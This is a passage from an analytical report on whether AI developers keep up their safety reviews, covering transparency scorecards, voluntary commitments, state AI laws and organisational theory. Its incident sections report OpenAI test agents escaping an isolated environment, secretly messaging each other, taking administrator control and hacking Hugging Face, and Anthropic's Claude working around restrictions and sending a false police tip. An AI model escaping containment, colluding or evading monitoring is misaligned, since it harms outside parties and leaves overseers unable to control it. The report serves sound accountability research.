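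Graders used the same 100 indicators in the first two editions. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and gave credit for facts first disclosed there. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several, for example, explained that they used no human labour to create training data. A company could therefore earn points by describing its existing practices.

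The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because so much changed at once. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that this was the first edition to revise the original indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers deliberately made several of them harder to satisfy. One new indicator covers whether developers measure and disclose how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it. No company did this adequately, so none received the point.

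The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI appeared for the first time and averaged roughly 22 points. Excluding them raises the 2025 average to about 49 and removes nearly half of the apparent fall.

Some companies also stopped preparing their own reports. The researchers had to search for information on six of the 13, including Mistral, whose score dropped by 37 points, and Anthropic, whose score dropped by only five. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, even though it wasn't among the six. Amazon lost just two points under the same new questions. A gap that wide suggests that Meta had become less open, though the new criteria may also have suited Amazon better.

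The best evidence is whether a company discloses a particular item from one year to the next, because a change in the scorecard's criteria can't affect that. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. Wan and colleagues found other cases in which a company had stopped publishing a particular item.

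This index is meant to capture falls in disclosure. Its scores mislead only if a reader treats them as a measure of safety, because a developer could lose points by publishing less about a review that was as thorough as ever. Companies generally published tests of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how much of this they could confirm.

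The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They accepted only evidence the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each, and then the whole team discussed any disagreements.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%, against an average of 53.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Many companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they didn't make models that produce either.

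Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. Credit required evidence that a company gave its team enough resources or the authority to act. This is close to what the Michigan hospitals provided, and it would be useful to measure again.

The study scored each company once, so it can't show whether OpenAI's 83.3% was an improvement, a decline or what the company would have done without any commitments. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 44.6%, but two extra months probably don't explain the 24-point gap. The early signers included most of the leading developers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their businesses already fitted the commitments better.

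A second round would have to follow the first one's scoring rules closely. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, or about seven per company, often because the commitments were vague. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so if a new team settled three of a company's doubtful cases differently, the company's score would change by ten points even if its practices stayed the same.

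### What public evidence cannot settle

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Scorecards may also change what companies disclose. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. If so, companies may first improve whatever is easiest to show, such as a published policy or a completed questionnaire, which could raise their scores without any change in their safety reviews.

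*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to check developers' safety claims, as Stelling and colleagues do. An auditor who could see how many hours the testers worked and the drafts of their report could tell whether a developer had shortened its review or only its system card.

In August 2026, Guidelight published an assessment of developers' internal safeguards. The assessment can serve as a baseline if Guidelight later asks the same companies the same questions and records any change in how it collects or grades the answers.

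## Incident reports, admissions and insider accounts from AI developers

Scorecards can only use what a company has chosen to publish. After an accident, the company has to explain more, and outsiders sometimes learn what its staff knew and when, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software, to help decide which safeguards a model needs. It was running the test on agents, which are models that work through a task on their own with software tools, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. In July the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm therefore came from part of a safety review, much as NASA's leak test had made damage to the O-rings more likely.

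### What OpenAI's staff knew and decided

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. OpenAI says agents in training runs had been leaving each other messages since 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and other agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom it told, or whether anyone made a decision about what it had seen.

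On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were exchanging messages and using a shared service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their activity crashed the shared service.

The next day, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version with some of the weaknesses fixed. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' messaging or understand its significance at that point.

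Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

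On 19 July another alert went off, this time about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies shared their findings and concluded that they were probably dealing with the same intruder. OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that the company learned of the breach a week late.

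OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. That is an understatement, because on 27 June, two weeks before any of the agents entered Hugging Face, responders had worked out much of what the agents were doing.

### Had the warnings become normal?

The decision on 27 June looks like normalization of deviance. Staff found agents doing something that the environment was supposed to prevent, investigated through the usual channel, and let the run continue. After the crash they repaired what had failed and restarted the evaluations on 7 July, similar to how NASA raised the pressure on its leak test and kept flying. They also had some reason not to be surprised by the behaviour. Models often earn a good score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem that affects every current frontier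 model.

But Vaughan described engineers who loosened their standard over several years, one accepted result at a time. OpenAI's report contains only one clear decision to tolerate a warning. About six weeks passed between the first observation and the restart, and on 5 July the staff plainly did not accept what they found.

OpenAI also doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons. They may have thought that agents had broken out of bounds before without harm, which would be normalization. Or they may have assumed that a hacking test naturally sets off security alarms, in which case they misjudged an unfamiliar situation rather than relaxing an earlier standard.

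### Who knew and who did not

Structural secrecy is a better explanation for the restart on 7 July. One team had seen the messaging in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't learned how significant it was. OpenAI writes that behaviour like this doesn't fit easily into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several kinds of specialist. A security engineer who finds a compromised server will want to repair and restart it, while a researcher who studies whether models do what their developers intend might care much more that the agents had started cooperating without permission.

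OpenAI's planned remedies suggest it reached a similar view. It is writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who can decide to pause or end the work. It wouldn't need to do this if these things had been clear in June.

The evidence on the leaders is thin, though. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether nobody told them about the messages or someone did and they failed to see why it mattered. If they received a full account and approved the restart anyway, structural secrecy is the wrong explanation. The company also has reason to prefer a version in which its senior people didn't know.

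### A review built for weaker models

It's also possible that OpenAI kept up its practices but its models became too capable for them. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models rated "Critical". The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI monitored some models' written reasoning, but concentrated on internal coding work and the largest training runs. The agents could therefore go largely unmonitored without anyone skipping a required step.

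The arrangement was also circular. The safeguards a model needs depend on how dangerous it is, and ExploitGym is one of the tests of that. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the model's full ability. That is sensible for a model too weak to escape from the test, but it becomes dangerous at about the level of ability where the result starts to matter for choosing safeguards.

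Other evidence from the same summer supports this explanation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time.

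OpenAI could have foreseen the gap, because METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned eighteen months earlier that tests before release do nothing to catch a model misbehaving during training or internal use. The old monitoring worked on 27 June. The alert went off and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, so the models' growing abilities don't explain what happened that day.

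The three explanations fit different dates. The outgrown review explains why so few people were watching in May, and structural secrecy probably explains much of the restart in July. Normalization might explain the decision in June, but so might a simple misjudgement by whoever was on call.

### Records that could separate the explanations

The most useful document would be a list of every security alert that OpenAI's evaluations set off in the previous year, with what staff decided each time and why. If staff used to stop a run for mild misbehaviour, and by June were letting worse behaviour continue on the grounds that earlier cases had been harmless, that would be normalization. The list would rule this out if it showed that the alert on 27 June was the first of its kind.

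An investigator testing for structural secrecy would need the messages teams sent each other from late May to 7 July, and whatever document authorised the restart. A memo that plainly described the agents' cooperation to the leaders before they approved anything would be strong evidence against structural secrecy.

OpenAI has some evidence on whether its models outgrew the review. After the incident, it searched millions of past training and evaluation runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the main model, and that the model had increasingly probed the systems around it. The company learned most of this in hindsight, which weakens the case for normalization, since people can't gradually come to accept behaviour they haven't seen. Searching the records of older models would also help show whether they had spent a year trying and failing to get out, which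 would mean OpenAI had missed a long series of warnings.

The outside investigation didn't cover these questions. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the earlier incidents in training. Their report therefore contains a lot about what the agents did while OpenAI's staff were unaware, but very little about what the staff had decided beforehand. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

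METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would help explain why the agents misbehaved, but investigators would also need interviews and internal messages, like those Vaughan had for NASA, to explain why people let the agents continue.

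### Anthropic's admissions

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted two different sorts of failure to follow its own policy. Some evaluations had been late or incomplete. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks in its test of models' ability to work independently. Anthropic thought the replacements made a better test, but its policy could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first.

Anthropic found these lapses by comparing what it had done with what its rules required, although no accident had forced it to look. Only a company with fairly specific rules can do this. If a company promises only to test "regularly", it has no deadline against which a test could be counted as three days late.

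The failures in 2026 happened during the tests themselves. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* mentions that both Anthropic and Meta had disclosed evaluations in which their models got into real organisations' systems. On 9 October Anthropic published another account, "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

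In one incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal.

How quickly a developer discovers an incident depends partly on whether the victim discovers it first. Hugging Face found its intruder before OpenAI did, whereas outsiders had little reason to notice a single false tip in a spam folder. If Anthropic's models had broken something valuable, the company might have heard within days.

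Greater model capability doesn't explain the Philadelphia case very well either. Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models and was already about nine months old. Any model with live internet access could have submitted a web form. The cause looks more like a weakness that had been in the test for some time.

In August, after the false tip but before its disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic may well have believed this. Its confidence shows that a company that hasn't yet checked its logs can conclude little from having no known incidents.

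### Reports of shorter testing at OpenAI

Almost all the evidence so far comes from the companies, and insiders sometimes give a different picture. In the best-known example, the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One person testing the forthcoming o3 model said that the checks had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

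OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it was confident in its methods. It may well be right about many tests. A developer can run a model through ten thousand biology questions overnight, and a longer deadline wouldn't improve the result. But automated tests are much less help in finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into the work.

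Later evidence supports part of the insiders' account. When OpenAI released o3 that month, METR wrote that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time with only simple tools. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) records complaints from the same period that OpenAI was publishing its safety reports late. In 2026, OpenAI also admitted to the Future of Life Institute that some outside testing had finished late.

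Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's reviews can still stop a release. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. But the delay came two months after the Hugging Face incident, during a pause in training, so it is weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI tested its models in spring 2025.

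The Financial Times's sources make a plausible case that OpenAI's safety testing thinned, at least in the time available to testers. Counting the tests on each model, the hours people spent on them and the problems they found would settle whether the tests also became less effective. OpenAI has those figures or could compile them.

### Automated risk reviews at Meta

In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents describing Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These assessments mostly cover changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. People had previously checked the changes for harm to privacy, children or public debate. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

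Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still examine new and complicated issues. But the documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety. That October, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automated systems had taken over much of the routine work.

This was an announced change of procedure, so it is closer to formal revision than to a practice that slipped unnoticed. Automation could even make the reviews more reliable, because software applies the same rules just as strictly to every questionnaire. The weak point is the questionnaire, because the team that wants to launch supplies the answers. If the team leaves out something awkward, a human reviewer might ask a follow-up question that the software wouldn't. Meta could measure how much the software misses by having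 experienced reviewers repeat a random sample of the automated decisions without seeing the results.

The institute's reviewers found in 2026 that Meta was doing more tests of its most capable models than before, so the plan should not be treated as evidence that those tests have weakened. Most of the automated reviews concern a different practice, but they show how quickly a large company can remove people from a practice once it decides their work is routine.

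### Candid companies and unhappy leavers

This kind of evidence makes honest companies look worse. OpenAI published a 37-page report that included the embarrassing decision of 27 June. A developer that never investigated, or kept its findings private, would have left nothing to criticise. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Ranking the companies by that list would partly measure how hard they looked and how much they disclosed.

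The same problem affects comparisons over time. Suppose a company's agents misbehave 20 times in six months and its monitoring catches 10% of the cases, so it finds two. The company then improves both its models and its monitoring. Over the next six months the agents misbehave ten times and the company catches 80% of the cases, so it finds eight. The published number has quadrupled even though the agents misbehaved half as often. OpenAI and Anthropic both started looking harder in 2026, so a rise in reported incidents would be weak evidence that their practices are getting worse.

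Insiders' accounts are biased in other ways. People who resign over safety are more likely to talk to a journalist than people who leave for a better salary, and journalists writing about safety are more likely to call them. Some insiders also have a stake in a dispute. For example, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in the same month as the Financial Times report. But current employees have jobs and shares to protect, so their silence doesn't mean they are satisfied.

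Former employees may still be right, and they are often the only people who both know what happened in a review and feel free to describe it. Their accounts are good evidence that a problem existed somewhere in the company, but not of how common it was. They are more convincing when they include checkable details, such as the number of days a tester had, than when they describe a general loss of interest in safety.

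Warnings from insiders can also change what a company does. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that former researchers' warnings and several resignations preceded OpenAI's discussion of slowing down in September 2026. But the warnings and resignations came soon after the security disclosures, so it's hard to say how much difference they made on their own.

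### The reforms of late 2026

After the incidents, OpenAI renewed its safety practices much as a drug factory does after an inspection, but on a much larger scale. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, uses tools. When the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

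This rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June. Staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas before they needed a reason to stop it. The night before NASA launched *Challenger*, the engineers who doubted the O-rings also had to justify stopping.

The new system was soon tested. On 20 September, an agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's account, the monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. That is a great improvement on July. But the staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was roughly five times as long as allowed by the rule OpenAI had announced about a month earlier.

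OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This removes the mechanical delay, but somebody still has to give the order.

Other measures affect the review as a whole. Under the approach OpenAI described in November, a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This could reduce structural secrecy, because a team that notices something odd in May now has a way to raise it that doesn't depend on its own manager. OpenAI also wants to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence,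 that a system is safe enough. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic responded to its own incidents in October by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The rule is simple, and breaches should be easy to detect. But some abilities are hard to test without the internet, so Anthropic will probably face requests for exceptions, and the conditions it sets for restoring access will matter more than the suspension.

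Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the researchers are right, OpenAI could keep all its new practices and still find them inadequate for its newer models in a year or two.

By early December 2026, the oldest of these reforms had been in place for less than five months, far too short a time to show that they last. Everyone involved still remembers the incident, and some of the work is still under way. In the hospitals that tracked hand-washing electronically, the decline began only after the twentieth month, and OpenAI's new monitoring won't have run that long until the spring of 2028. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, according to OpenAI. A manager who needs more capacity for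 a launch could get it by cutting back on monitoring.

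## How organisations keep or lose a practice compared with individuals

A company may drop a practice that most of its staff want to keep, or continue one that hardly any of them care about. For example, a manager at OpenAI could cut back on monitoring to free up computers for a launch, even if the people who run the monitoring object. Nobody else can end a person's flossing habit this way. A company can also protect a practice in ways that a person can't, such as by hiring someone whose whole job is to carry it out. Economists and sociologists have spent decades studying how organisations keep or lose practices, mostly by looking at organisational routines, which are repeated patterns of action that several people carry out together.

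### Routines as skills and as truces

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, compared a company's routines to a person's skills. An experienced driver changes gear without being able to explain exactly how, and a company can likewise do things that nobody in it could fully write down. Companies "remember by doing", as Nelson and Winter put it, because much of the knowledge is in the people who do the work, so a manual is a poor backup. If an AI developer stopped running laboratory trials for two years, it would still have the instructions, but the people who knew how to run a trial well might have forgotten how or left.

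Their book also treats a routine as a truce between people who want different things. In the invented company from the first section, the product team might want a two-week review and the safety group a six-week one, and they have settled on four. Neither side reopens the argument for every model, because doing so would take time and it could end up with a worse deal. This helps explain how a practice can last without much enthusiasm. It also suggests that a practice can end abruptly if the balance between the two sides shifts, because the head of safety resigns or a competitor takes the lead. A truce can also hinder improvements. If a tester wants to replace an outdated test, the product team may see this as an attempt to extend the review to five weeks.

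Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, looked for the individual skills involved in a routine. Procedural memory is memory for how to do something, like riding a bicycle, and is fairly automatic and hard to put into words. In their experiment, pairs of people working on a shared task developed interlocking patterns of action much like an organisation's routines. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded from the pairs' behaviour that each person had stored their own part in procedural memory. The experiment tests the skill part of the theory but not the truce, because two people in a laboratory have no managers or launch dates. Cohen and Bacdayan also warn that people sometimes carry a routine automatically into a situation it doesn't suit.

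Routines change as well as persist, as Feldman and Pentland (2003) discuss in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*. They distinguish the general idea of a routine (its ostensive aspect) from what specific people do at specific times and places (its performative aspect). At the invented company, the general idea might be "we run a novice trial with an outside biologist before release", and the performance would be what two testers and sixty novices did in a particular week in March.

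Staff rely on a general idea of what a review involves, and that idea changes with the reviews they carry out. When the biologist can't come to one review, everyone sees it as an exception. After four reviews without her, a new tester will learn that the testers run the trial alone, so thinning can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The written policy may still mention a biologist, because it is separate from both the staff's idea of a review and any review they carry out.

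The same process can improve a routine, as when a tester adds a check that catches a problem and colleagues copy it. Feldman and Pentland offer a theory of how routines change, but they don't measure whether improvements or cuts are more common. Under production pressure, cuts are probably more common, because skipping a step saves someone time that day, while an extra check may not find anything for years.

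### Rules kept for show

All of this assumes that the company intended the routine to be effective. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them to. Having the right department or procedure brings trust and money and helps an organisation avoid accusations of negligence, whether or not it improves the work. If staff followed every such rule exactly, the rules would hinder the work and conflict with each other. So organisations tend to let daily work differ from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting too closely, set vague goals and leave the work to professionals.

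Meyer and Rowan expected a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its actual work mostly where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers and governments can find faults in a car by inspecting it, but it is much harder to show that a school has produced a faulty graduate. A safety review is more like the school, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that it prevented. AI developers were also under outside pressure to have a policy, and several published their first one within days of the French summit. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, we should expect a gap between those policies and the developers' work.

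The gap needn't involve dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan think people in decoupled organisations mostly trust each other to do their jobs, and that many work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. In a safety review that trust can be dangerous, because the executive may assume the safety group questioned the testers, while the safety group assumes the testers would have mentioned anything serious.

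Decoupling is different from decay because a company whose first review was mostly for show can hold a fifth that is just as empty without having lost anything. We can tell the two apart by how the company behaved when the rule was new. Only a week after publishing a limit for lying, xAI released a model that scored well above it. A practice can't fade in a week, so if the limit did apply to that model, the rule was never properly connected to the work. Anthropic's early policy made many teams change their products, so it is hard to describe as show. If Anthropic's reviews are weaker in five years, decay will describe the change better than decoupling.

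Meyer and Rowan set out propositions and illustrate them, but they do not test how often organisations' rules are decoupled from their work. One of their examples is that hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates. The Michigan intensive care units, by contrast, paid attention to their infection counts for years. An organisation can evidently reconnect its rules and its work if it has an outcome to measure and someone who wants to know the result.

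### Memory, cues and who pays

Unlike a person's habit, a company's memory is spread over many people and their files. *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines*, which simulates routines on a computer, gives the people in its model three kinds of memory: procedural, declarative and transactive. Declarative memory holds facts, such as the threshold for biology, and transactive memory is knowing who knows what. A company can look up its threshold in a file, but when an experienced tester leaves, her colleagues may no longer know which outside biologist spotted the problem with last year's trial. Information in one part of a company also doesn't reach the rest by itself, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

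Companies can preserve cues more easily than individuals can. A person who moves house may lose the cue for a habit without noticing, but a company can schedule a review for every January and July and pay someone to send reminders. These will still arrive after everyone who agreed to the review has left. However, a reminder only prompts people, and postponing a review is easier than ignoring a craving.

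The biggest difference is probably in who gains when somebody skips a step. A person who doesn't floss saves two minutes now and may need a filling later, so the same person gets the benefit and pays the cost. In a company, the product team gets the earlier launch, while the harm may fall on strangers, as it did on Hugging Face. Suppose that skipping a week of review earns the company $10 million and adds a 1-in-50 chance of doing $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is:

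$1 billion × 1/50 = $20 million

The damage is twice the gain, but the company still comes out ahead unless it expects to pay for at least half of the damage. This incentive would remain even if everyone involved were conscientious and well informed. A tester who objects takes a personal risk for a benefit that goes mostly to people she will never meet.

People and companies also differ in how they change their rules. Someone on a diet can relax it without telling anybody. In a company, one tired tester can't abolish the novice trial, because she has to follow the rule until someone with authority changes it. That protects a practice against small lapses, but less so against a single decision at the top, since an executive can end it for hundreds of people in an afternoon. Smokers usually can't end their habit that quickly.

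### How quickly the founders become a minority

Unlike an individual keeping a habit, a growing company may, after two years, consist mostly of people who weren't there when the practice began.

Take a company with 100 staff on the day it introduces its safety review. Each year 30% of the remaining original staff leave, and the total headcount doubles. After two years, 100 × 0.7², or 49, of the original staff are left in a company of 400. More generally, the share who were present at the start is:

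(0.7 / 2)^t = 0.35^t

where t is the number of years. This gives 35% after one year, about 12% after two and about 4% after three. Growth matters more than departures here. If nobody had left, the original staff would still be only 25% of the company after two years. If people had left at the same rate but the company had replaced them without growing, the share would be 49%.

A five-person review team chosen at random after two years would include nobody from the original staff about half the time (0.88^5 ≈ 0.53). Most newcomers will also have learned the review from other newcomers.

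These rates are invented, and a real safety team could be much more stable than the company around it. Companies can also slow the loss by training new staff, as the Michigan hospitals did, or by recording why each requirement exists, as the US Navy's reactor programme does. The reasons are particularly worth recording because newcomers who don't know them can follow an instruction but can't judge when it has stopped making sense.

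Turnover can sometimes help a safety practice. People who have approved scores of 21 and 23 have a reason to believe that 26 is fine, but a newcomer who reads the policy might ask why the team approves scores above the limit of 20. However, if her colleagues tell her on her first day that scores in the twenties are normal, she will never have known the older standard. She is more likely to ask if she comes from somewhere with stricter habits, and if she reads the policy before meeting the team.

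### Should a safety review be automatic?

Research on habits suggests that people keep up a practice more easily once it takes no thought. But people do an automatic action in much the same way whenever the cue appears, and a safety review is supposed to find out whether a new model differs from the last one. A team could therefore review every model on schedule for years, with all the usual tests, and still miss one that differs in an important way.

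Reviews are especially easy to do on autopilot because nearly all of them end in approval. Suppose one model in 20 ought to be stopped and the company holds ten reviews a year. The chance that no such model comes up in the first year is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Over three years it is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so a reviewer could approve 30 models in a row and be right every time. Ten reviews a year are too few to form a habit in the strict sense, but she would have had a lot of practice at approving models without ever having to stop one.

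A company can automate the trigger for a safety review and leave the judgement to people. Its release software can block a model from going to customers until a named reviewer has entered a decision. Reviewers can work from a checklist that includes what happens when the model has access to laboratory software. The company can also assign the work to dedicated staff who have no launch of their own to protect. These measures may even help reviewers think, since they no longer have to remember when a review is due or fight to get one.

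The reply is convincing about omission, but gates and checklists do much less to prevent thinning. A gate can show that a reviewer entered a decision, but not whether she studied the results for three days or three minutes. Clicking through it may become automatic, as ticking the surgical checklist did at the children's hospital. A gate on public release also doesn't cover models that only the company's staff use. And the company will want a way to override the gate in an emergency, which it may then use for ordinary deadlines. It would be worth counting the overrides and sending the total to the board.

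Dedicated staff have a different weakness, which is that executives may ignore their work. Meyer and Rowan observed that organisations often delegate work to professionals and then don't look at it closely. A company could give its safety team a good budget and interesting work while executives made decisions without consulting the team. The team needs a role in those decisions as well as time to prepare for them.

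Reviewers could, with little effort, make the judgement harder to do by rote by writing down, before they see the results, what score would make them refuse and which novices they will exclude. If the invented company's safety group had settled beforehand how to treat novices with laboratory experience, it could have excluded them and recalculated, or accepted that 21 was over the limit. If it had done neither, it would at least have had to notice that it was changing its mind.

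### What the new laws require

A company can remove its own gates and checklists, but it needs a legislature to repeal a law. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force the longest, since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of internal use, and they must review it at least once a year. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and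 how far outsiders were involved.

The law lets each company set its own thresholds and decide how strict its safeguards should be, and it doesn't require an independent audit. It requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not the regular summaries that large developers send it about internal use. The three-month schedule for these summaries gives companies a cue even when no launch is planned, but it is a much weaker check than a drug factory inspection because nobody from the state visits.

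Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm. These are a loss of control or a stolen model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, even if no harm results, when the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

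The state said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet this standard. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should have accepted his stricter original bill. Legislators had also narrowed the later law. Their amendments limited some types of incident to those that result in harm, made the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. A law that applies only after injuries can renew attention after a disaster, but it would probably not have covered most of NASA's burnt O-rings.

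The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the attorney general enforces the law in court and that the law protects employees who report catastrophic risks from retaliation. The fine depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher thinks $1 million is too little to deter a company such as Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $20 billion when she wrote. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes, though fines for several violations could total more than $1 million.

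New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same limits for computing power and revenue. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. As in California, the public can't obtain the reports under public records law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that the Illinois law starts in 2027.

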